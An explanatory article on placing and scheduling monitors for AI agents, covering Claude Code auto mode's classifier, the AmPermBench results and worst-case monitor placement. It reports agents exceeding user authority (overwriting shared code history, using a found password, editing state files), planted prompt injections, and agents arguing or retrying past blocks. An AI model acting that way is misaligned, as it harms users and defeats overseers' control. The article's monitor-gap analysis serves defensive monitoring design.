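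At a false alarm rate of 1%, the probe by itself caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues consider both too weak to act directly on users at that rate. As a first filter, the probe can run at a much higher false alarm rate, because its false alarms only waste computation. They also point to a method by Hua and colleagues (2025) that chooses how to combine several monitors under a cost limit. It uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on maximizing the detection rate for a given false alarm rate.

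### Checking a random share

If the shop checks a random *q*% of its tool calls, the cost of checking, the number of one-off failures caught and the number of false alarms all fall to *q*% of what they would be if it checked every call. With a 20% sample, a monitor that would otherwise catch 60% of one-off harmful calls catches 12%.

Unlike a good cascade, sampling therefore doesn't increase the number of catches per unit of budget, but it lets the shop use a remainder too small for a full monitor. With a budget of 20 units, the best set without sampling uses 12 and scores 0.759. The other eight units are enough to check 40% of tool outputs, which raises the score to about 0.796.

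Repeated failures are easier to catch. If a run contains *k* harmful calls and the monitor would catch each one with probability *d*, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − *qd*)ᵏ,

with *q* written as a fraction and all draws and errors independent. For ten harmful calls, a 20% sample and a 60% detection rate, this is 72%. The program has to decide afresh for each call. If it instead selects 20% of runs and checks every call in them, it can't catch more than 20% of failing runs, however many harmful calls each contains.

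Failures can also repeat across runs, and sampling is better at finding a recurring problem than at stopping a particular leak. Suppose 30 customers ask about the kettle, and each time the agent reads the recall page with the planted instruction. A monitor that checks 10% of pages, and detects the instruction 70% of the time when it checks, has an 89% chance of raising at least one alarm. But if such customers keep coming, the first alarm will come on average with the 14th, and earlier customers' addresses may already have leaked by then.

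Cheap monitors may make sampling unnecessary. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) presents Gleipnir, a monitor that gives its verdict in one pass without writing out its reasoning. The larger version matched the strongest reasoning monitor in the comparison at 1/229 of the cost. The paper argues that at such prices an operator can check every action. The ratio may partly reflect how the costs were calculated, because the paper uses the price of a chip for Gleipnir but takes the reasoning monitors' costs from an earlier study. The best monitors also scored close to the maximum on this test, so the results don't show which would do better on harder cases.

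### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode combines exemptions with a cascade. Without it, Claude Code asks the user to approve most commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention to them. Anthropic announced auto mode as a research preview in March 2026 in *Auto mode for Claude Code* and explained the design in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

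Auto mode has monitors at two checkpoints. At tool output, a probe scans files, web pages and command results for prompt injection. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning before the agent reads the text, but doesn't remove it. At tool input, a classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, can block the action.

In auto mode, the classifier doesn't check tools that only read or search, actions that the user has allowed by rule, or edits to files inside the project. It checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Auto mode suspends any user rule that is too broad, such as one that allows every Python command, which would let the agent run almost any program without a check.

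The classifier is itself a cascade. Its first stage answers only yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same text, reasons in writing and decides. Anthropic tested both versions on three sets of actions:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
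|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An agent's action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized, for example by using a password it happened to find. The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. It also wrongly clears about one in nine of the overeager actions the first stage flagged.

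Since nearly all real actions are harmless, the second stage runs on about 8.5% of the actions the first stage checks. If it used ten times as much compute as the first, the cascade would use an average of 1 + 0.085 × 10 = 1.85 units per action, compared with 10 for reasoning about every action. The actual saving may be larger because the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's processing of the text.

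The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only about nine misses among 52 actions. The 95% interval is about 9% to 30%, using Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples than the margin-of-error formula used earlier. The sample may also be biased, because it contains actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards and leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history. The classifier then treats the request as permission for the overwrite.

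### What the classifier does not read

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool outputs or the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the tool outputs because instructions planted in them could mislead the classifier as well as the agent. It removes the explanations because the agent might use them to get a bad action approved, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed to it.

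Anthropic also found that adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs to the classifier's input made it worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that the user had plainly asked for.

Hiding tool outputs from the classifier removes information it may need to judge an action. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got that ID from a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this loss in exchange for better protection against injections.

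### AmPermBench and the exempt file edits

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests where the user's goal is clear but the limits of the permission are not. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests, 32 for each of four tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. Within each task, the requests vary in how precisely they name the target, how many objects an action could affect and how risky the environment is.

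According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a team ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus labelled the agent's actions, and people verified the labels. Of the agent's 253 actions that changed something, 142 went beyond the user's authority. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81% (95% interval: 74% to 87%).

The published totals and percentages also show how many of the misses came from exempt file edits:

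| | Unauthorized, blocked | Unauthorized, allowed | Authorized, blocked | Authorized, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| Exempt file edits | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |

The exempt edits caused 51 of the 115 misses (44%). The agent often made these edits when the command-line program it expected was missing, changing the files that recorded the system's state instead. As with the paths that bypass tool checks, the classifier's quality made no difference to these misses. On the task of removing stored files, the miss rate reached 93%.

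Anthropic gives two reasons for the exemption. Routine edits to source code don't have to wait for a check, and developers can review the changes later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. These are good reasons for ordinary code, but they are weaker for a file that another program reads and acts on immediately, because restoring the old version doesn't undo what that program did.

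Removing the exemption would have helped only a little in this test. The classifier caught about 30% of the unauthorized actions it checked. If it had caught the same share of the unauthorized edits, it would have stopped about 15 more actions and lowered the overall miss rate from 81% to about 70%. It would also have run 93 more checks and, at its 32% false alarm rate on this benchmark, blocked about 13 more authorized actions.

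The 81% is compatible with Anthropic's 17% because Ji and colleagues chose deliberately ambiguous requests, while Anthropic drew its sample from real sessions. An operator whose users give vague instructions may get results closer to the 81%.

### Changes since auto mode became the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans from 14 August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, and the standard classifier is Claude Sonnet 5. In many sessions, the server now checks actions as part of the agent's own model requests instead of through separate classifier requests. *Claude Code Auto Mode* dates this change to 19 September.

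Read-only actions and edits in the working directory still skip the classifier, except when they involve sensitive files such as Claude Code's own settings and the scripts that run when a terminal opens. A feature called Code Mode creates another gap, because the classifier reads the agent's code once before it runs but doesn't check the individual tool calls the code makes.

The classifier also gets more context than it did in March. When a command could destroy unsaved work, Claude Code first checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. Before code leaves the machine, the system checks whether the destination is public or private. The classifier can use these facts without reading text that an attacker might have written.

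Anthropic reports better results on clearly dangerous actions. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the organizers replaced one approval request per session with a dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. In another test, Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI safety, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterward.

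Recognizing a command that looks dangerous is easier than deciding whether an ambiguous permission covers an action. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues reran the AmPermBench requests on newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 unauthorized actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones. OpenAI's Codex missed 93% of unauthorized actions and Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 80%, with each rate based on that agent's own actions.

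These counts include only actions that reached a classifier, so the most comparable earlier figure for Claude Code is 70%. The lower rate may not be a real improvement. With only 24 actions, the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 72%. When the team resubmitted the same actions twice, the classifier missed 10 the first time and 16 the second.

### Missing rules and missing context

A better classifier could not have prevented most of these misses. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of project tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. Switching to stronger models did not reliably help.

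Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false alarm rate from 42% to 2%. When the team reran the tasks with these sentences, none of the three agents proposed an unauthorized action. The sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a real user's instructions may not be.

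The study also helps measure how hiding tool outputs affects misses. In tests of nine models under a common procedure, showing the outputs did not reduce misses overall when the requests left out the rules. When the requests stated the rules, showing the outputs cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The difference was largest for cancelling jobs by number, where the miss rate fell from 60% to 4%. However, nobody had planted instructions in these outputs, so the test doesn't measure the risk that Anthropic wanted to avoid.

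A clear rule could cost the kettle shop less than a second monitor. The shop could state that the agent may look up only the orders of the customer it is serving, and have its own software identify that customer's account to the monitor. The monitor could then judge a lookup of order 4417 without reading whole database records.

### False alarms over a long run

Even at auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% per check, 200 independent checks have about a 55% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). With only the first stage of the cascade, which has a rate of 8.5% per check, the chance would pass 50% after eight checks.

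False alarms also make it hard to interpret the number of denials. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per check, a session with 26 checks would have about a 10% chance of a denial from false alarms alone. Gusto would have to review a sample of denials to estimate how many were justified.

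If every false alarm ended the session, more than half of the 200-check sessions would fail. Auto mode avoids this by returning the denial to the agent as the result of its tool call. The denial includes the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. According to Anthropic, the agent usually needs only one retry after a false alarm. The shop could do the same with web searches. If the monitor blocked a query containing the customer's address, the agent could remove the address and search again, and the customer would notice only a short delay.

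Letting the agent retry after a denial gives a harmful action more chances to get through. If the classifier misses 17% of overeager actions and the agent tries three versions of one, the chance that at least one passes is about 43%, assuming independent errors. Claude Code's auto mode therefore goes back to asking the user for approval after three denials in a row or 20 in a session.

False alarms tend to cluster. If they were independent, three in a row would almost never happen. But a classifier that doesn't recognize a company's own server, for example, may block every attempt to use it. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

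The limit offers less protection when no user is there to ask. In March, an unattended session ended when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, Claude Code now blocks the action but lets the agent continue, so it can keep trying. The shop's support agent also runs without a supervisor, so the shop should end the run after a few denials and pass the customer to a staff member.

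## Placement against an attacker who knows the layout

The scores so far hold only if each kind of failure keeps its share of the total, whatever the shop monitors. An attacker who knows the layout can change those shares by choosing the failure that is least likely to be caught, so a set of monitors with a good average score may catch almost nothing.

Different attackers can choose different rows of the shop's table. A customer can make a harmful request or try to get private data into the reply, while someone who plants text on the recall page can cause only an injection. No attacker can choose the third row, because it covers the agent exceeding its authority unprompted. The shop may not know what an attacker can do, so to be cautious, the calculations below include all four rows unless stated otherwise.

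### The worst row for each pair

Suppose the shop can monitor two checkpoints, all checkpoints use the same share of the budget, and monitors miss independently. The table shows how much of each failure each pair of checkpoints catches.

| Pair | Average | Harmful request | Injection | Exceeded authority | Private data | Worst row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool input, model output | 71% | 70% | 68% | 73% | 80% | **68%** |
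| Tool input, tool output | 68% | 50% | 88% | 70% | 20% | **20%** |
| Tool input, user input | 63% | 90% | 60% | 70% | 0% | **0%** |
| Tool output, model output | 50% | 40% | 76% | 10% | 84% | **10%** |
| User input, tool output | 46% | 80% | 70% | 0% | 20% | **0%** |
| User input, model output | 37% | 88% | 20% | 10% | 80% | **10%** |

The pair of tool input and model output ranks first on both measures, but the order of the other pairs differs. Monitoring tool input and user input catches 63% of failures on average, only eight points less than the best pair, but misses every leak of private data in the answer.

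The best pair on average can also be a poor choice against an attacker. If late alarms at model output don't count, monitors at tool input and tool output have the highest average catch rate. But they catch only 20% of private data leaks, while monitors at tool input and model output catch at least half of every kind of failure. Even these lowest catch rates may be too high, because fixed tests can understate what a determined attacker can do.

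### Why greedy selection can fail

Write *F*ᵢ(*S*) for the share of failure *i* that the set *S* catches. The max-min problem is to choose *S* within the budget so that the smallest of these shares is as large as possible:

max over *S* of minᵢ *F*ᵢ(*S*).

Krause, McMahan and colleagues describe this as a game in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*. The operator chooses a set of observations, then the opponent sees it and picks the scenario in which that set performs worst.

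With four checkpoints, the shop can solve the problem by reading down the last column of a table. With hundreds of candidate monitors, it needs an algorithm, and greedy selection can fail completely. The paper shows this with two scenarios and four sensors. In the shop's terms, suppose there are two kinds of attack, injections and harmful requests, and four candidate monitors:

- Monitor A catches every injection and no harmful requests.
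- Monitor B catches every harmful request and no injections.
- Rules C and D each catch 2% of both kinds, and they never catch the same attack.

The shop can choose two. A and B together catch everything, but neither raises the worst row alone, because the other kind of attack still gets through every time. Greedy selection on the worst row therefore picks C first, which raises that row to 2%. Adding A or B next would leave it at 2%, so greedy selection picks D and finishes at 4%. If the rules were weaker, its result would be even closer to zero.

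The example also shows that the worst-row score isn't submodular, even though each *F*ᵢ is. Monitor B adds nothing to an empty set but 100 percentage points to a set that contains A. A submodular score has diminishing returns, so B's gain could not grow as other monitors were added.

Krause and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the best worst-case score, however small, without using more than the allowed number of sensors.

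### How SATURATE works

Krause's team therefore designed SATURATE, short for the submodular saturation algorithm, which they also present in a longer article, *Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (2008). It turns the worst-case problem into a series of problems that greedy selection handles well:

1. Guess a target level *c* that every scenario should reach. The first guess is halfway between zero and the worst row with all monitors switched on.
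2. Cap each scenario's score at *c*, so that catching more than *c* of one failure earns no extra credit.
3. Average the capped scores over the *m* scenarios: (1/*m*) × Σᵢ min(*F*ᵢ(*S*), *c*).
4. Add monitors greedily until this average equals *c*, which happens only when every scenario has reached *c*.
5. If this took more monitors than allowed, lower the target. Otherwise, save the set and raise the target. Repeat until the range of possible targets is small enough.

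The capped average is submodular because capping a monotone submodular score and averaging both preserve diminishing returns, as Dutta and colleagues explain. It also reflects partial progress, which the worst row's score does not. In the two-attack example with a target of 50%, monitor A raises the capped average from zero to 25%, while each rule raises it by only 2%. The algorithm picks A, then B, and reaches the target with two monitors.

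With all four monitors, the lowest catch rate in the shop's table is 73%, for exceeded authority, so the first target is half that, 36.5%. Greedy selection reaches it with the tool input and model output monitors. The same pair also reaches the next two targets, about 55% and 64%, but misses the 68.4% target because it catches only 68% of injections. Further rounds narrow the range around 68%, the highest worst-row rate that any pair achieves. In Krause and colleagues' experiments, 10 to 15 rounds were usually enough.

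The guarantee compares SATURATE with the best set of *k* monitors. SATURATE finds a set whose worst row is at least as good, but the set may contain up to α*k* monitors, where

α = 1 + ln(maxₛ Σᵢ *F*ᵢ(*s*)).

The expression in brackets is the largest total score that any single monitor *s* gets across all scenarios. The formula requires whole-number scores. If each monitor either always or never catches a given scenario, and the most scenarios any monitor catches is 20, α is about 4. The algorithm might then need 20 monitors to match the best five. Krause and colleagues also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a substantially smaller factor, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

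When monitors use different shares of the budget, the algorithm divides each monitor's gain by its share, and the guarantee then limits the total share used instead of the number of monitors. If detection rates aren't whole numbers, the operator first multiplies all scores by a common denominator, which makes α larger. In the shop's table, α is almost eight, so the guarantee is useless for a choice among four checkpoints. In practice, the team runs the algorithm with α set to 1, which keeps the set within the allowed size but gives up the guarantee.

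*Randomized Greedy Methods for Weak Submodular Sensor Selection with Robustness Considerations* (2024) later extended the method to scores that are only roughly submodular. It also saves time by considering only a random sample of candidates in each greedy round, so its guarantee holds with high probability instead of always.

### Worst-case results on the water network

The water competition tested designs against random contaminations, but Krause and colleagues also used its large network to study an attacker who sees the sensor locations before attacking. They kept the 3,424 scenarios that affect at least 10% of the network and placed up to 30 sensors. They compared SATURATE with greedy selection on the worst case and with simulated annealing, which tries random swaps of locations, keeping every swap that helps and, mostly early in the search, some that don't.

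Greedy selection made no progress on worst-case detection time. The simulation ran for 48 hours, and an undetected contamination counted as 48 hours. The worst case stayed at 48 hours until the sensors covered every scenario, so before that point no single sensor looked better than another. Simulated annealing did poorly for the same reason, and SATURATE beat both.

The algorithms' results were closer when the goal was to minimize the largest number of people affected by any one contamination. Greedy selection did reasonably well, and simulated annealing sometimes beat SATURATE. Some contaminations harm far more people than others, so each time a sensor covers the most harmful one, the worst-case score improves, and that improvement guides the search.

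If some failures do much more damage than others, an operator could therefore try greedy selection first and check the result against SATURATE. If many failures are equally bad, greedy selection is likely to get stuck. This would happen with the shop's table if several rows started at zero and no single monitor covered them all.

Krause and colleagues found that designs for the worst case also did reasonably well on average, while designs for the average often did badly in the worst case. They saw the same pattern when choosing rain-measuring sites from 167 locations in the Pacific Northwest. This suggests that planning for the worst case may not reduce average performance much, though neither test involved an AI agent.

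The same approach can prepare for monitors that stop working. In *Sensor Placement for Outbreak Detection in Computer Security*, Krause, McMahan and colleagues apply SATURATE to detecting viruses that spread through a computer network, and allow for sensors that fail by accident or because an attacker manipulates them. In the shop's table, all four monitors catch at least 73% of each type of failure. If the tool-input monitor goes down, the other three catch only 10% of the runs in which the agent exceeds its authority. A second tool-input monitor that overlaps with the first would add little to the shop's average, but it would protect against this loss.

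### Randomised checking as a game

A fixed set of monitors leaves the same gaps in every run. An operator can instead choose monitors at random for each run, so that an attacker who knows the probabilities still doesn't know which ones will be active. Software can switch monitors on and off between runs, which water utilities can't easily do with sensors that stay in place.

Suppose the shop can afford one unit of checking per run, enough for a monitor at user input or at model output but not both. A malicious customer can make a harmful request or try to get private data into the reply. The shop commits to running the user-input monitor with probability *p* and the model-output monitor otherwise. The customer learns *p* and picks the attack that is less likely to be caught:

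- The shop catches a harmful request with probability 0.8*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.4*p*.
- It catches a private data leak with probability 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 − 0.8*p*.

The customer does better with a harmful request if *p* is below one third, and with a leak if it is above. At one third, both attacks have the same chance of detection.

| Monitor that runs | Harmful request | Private data | Worst row |
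|---|---|---|---|
| User input, always | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Model output, always | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| User input in one third of runs, model output in the rest | 53% | 53% | 53% |

Randomising raises the guaranteed detection rate from 40% to 53% without increasing the budget. One third is the best probability, because any other makes one of the attacks easier. A second unit of budget would help much more, because running both monitors every time catches at least 80% of either attack.

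Randomising also helps little when a fixed set has no serious gap. If the shop can run two monitors of equal cost, placing them on tool input and model output catches at least 68% of each type of failure. Monitoring tool output instead of model output in one run out of 20 raises that minimum only to 69%.

*Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (Dahan, Sela and Amin, 2017) studies a larger version of this game. An inspection agency has *b* detectors that it can move around a network, such as a city's gas pipes, and an attacker targets one or more components. Each detector catches every attack on the components it monitors. If monitoring the whole network takes *n* detectors and the agency has fewer, it can rotate its *b* detectors among those *n* positions so that each position has a detector with probability *b*/*n*. It then detects at least *b*/*n* of the attacks on average,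 wherever they occur.

The attacker can limit what the agency detects in a similar way. If there are *m* components so far apart that no detector can watch two of them, the attacker can spread its attacks evenly among them, and the agency can't expect to detect more than *b*/*m* of the attacks. When *n* and *m* are equal, the two limits are equal and the rotation is optimal.

Suppose an operator needs ten monitors to cover every tool but can run only three at a time. Rotating them at random gives each tool a 30% chance of being monitored. A fixed set of three would leave at least one tool unmonitored, and an attacker who knew the layout could use it. Monitors also miss some attacks. If each one catches at least 60% of the attacks it checks, rotation catches at least 18%. That is a weak defence for a tool that can do irreversible damage, so the operator should keep a monitor on such a tool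 in every run.

Security agencies already use randomised checks. An and Tambe report that Los Angeles International Airport has used a program called ARMOR since 2007 to randomise checkpoints on its access roads and the routes of its dog patrols. Related programs schedule US air marshals and Coast Guard patrols. Their use shows that randomised schedules are practical, but it doesn't show how many attacks they prevent.

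An operator with 240 candidate monitors can't list every possible set and give each a probability. *Randomized Sensing in Adversarial Environments*, by Krause, Roper and Golovin, presents RSense, an algorithm that finds near-optimal random schedules for such problems, as long as detection is submodular in each scenario.

### Choosing places and schedules together

An operator may have to make a lasting choice about where monitors can run, then choose which ones to use each time. Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram (2026) combine the two decisions in *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection*, though they study simulated physical intruders, not language-model agents.

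The defender mounts a limited number of sensors, such as security cameras, and regularly picks a new random direction for each one. The intruder chooses a path without seeing the current directions. For each possible placement, the program computes the best random schedule of directions against the intruder's best random choice of path. The value of that game is the placement's score, and greedy selection adds the sensor that raises the score most.

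The number of joint settings in the scheduling game grows quickly as sensors are added. Ten sensors with four directions each have 1,048,576. Bhargav and colleagues avoid searching them all by calculating each sensor's best reply separately, and they prove that the combined replies are the best reply for the whole group.

The framework's test environment was a grid of 19 by 19 cells divided into nine rooms, with 14 places for sensors and 50 paths for the intruder. Each sensor covered three cells in one of four directions and usually had a detection rate between 20% and 80%. In problems small enough to solve exactly, greedy placement reached 92% of the best possible score on average and found the optimum in more than half the cases. The full method also scored higher than versions that chose the placement, the schedule or both at random.

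The 92% refers to a score, not a detection rate. The score is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the chance that the sensors miss the intruder, and it can make an unreliable schedule look good. Suppose a schedule misses the intruder every time in half of the runs and only 4% of the time in the other half. It gets the same score as a schedule that misses 20% of the time in every run, but it actually misses 52% of intruders. A team that adapts the method should also calculate the ordinary detection rate.

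For an agent, placement would mean building the hooks that let a monitor inspect a tool, and scheduling would mean choosing which monitors to use on each run. Planning both together could show whether a new hook is worth building when its monitor will be used on only some runs. The grid results can't show how much this would help, because in the grid the sensors' errors are independent and the intruder has a known list of paths.

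### Minimum levels for each failure

The main objection to worst-case planning is that it can use most of the budget on unlikely failures. Suppose the shop already monitors tool input and model output. Also monitoring user input takes one unit of the budget and raises the average from 71% to 76%, but the worst row stays at 68%, so a worst-case planner sees no benefit. Monitoring tool output instead takes 20 units and raises the worst row to 70%, so the planner would choose it if the budget allowed.

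The worst-case score also becomes useless if the shop adds a row for even one rare failure that none of its monitors can detect. Every set of monitors then has a worst row of zero, so the score can't distinguish between them. Krause and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the maximum can seem too pessimistic, but they reply that their worst-case designs still had good averages. This doesn't help with a failure that no sensor can detect.

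The shop can avoid both problems by combining weights with minimum levels. It sets a minimum detection rate ℓᵢ for each failure that an attacker could exploit, and then maximises the weighted average among the sets that meet every minimum:

maximise Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*F*ᵢ(*S*), subject to *F*ᵢ(*S*) ≥ ℓᵢ for every *i* and the checking budget.

A rare failure that does little harm can have a minimum of zero. The weights can include damage as before, so once the shop has met the minimums, it can still prioritise the failures that matter most.

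For example, suppose the shop requires 60% detection for injections and 50% for private data in the answer, with a budget of 12 units. Monitoring tool input and model output meets both minimums and uses 11 units, which leaves one for user input. Monitoring only tool input and user input would not meet both minimums, even if its average detection rate were high.

A small increase in a minimum can greatly increase the monitoring required. If the shop raises the minimum for injections from 60% to 70%, it has to monitor tool output. Monitoring tool output and model output meets both minimums with the fewest units, 21, but catches only 50% of failures on average. To keep a high average as well, the shop would also need to monitor tool input, for a total of 31 units.

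The current set's 68% is only two points below the 70% minimum. If the shop measured each detection rate on 50 runs, that figure has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the shop should run more tests before adding 20 units of checking.

When there are many candidate monitors, the operator can adapt SATURATE by capping each failure's score at its own minimum instead of at a common target. Greedy selection adds monitors until every failure reaches its minimum, and the operator uses the remaining budget to raise the weighted average. If the budget runs out first, another set of monitors may still meet every minimum within the budget, because greedy selection doesn't always find the set that uses the least of it. If even running every monitor wouldn't meet the minimums, the operator needs better monitors or has to take the risky tool away from the agent.
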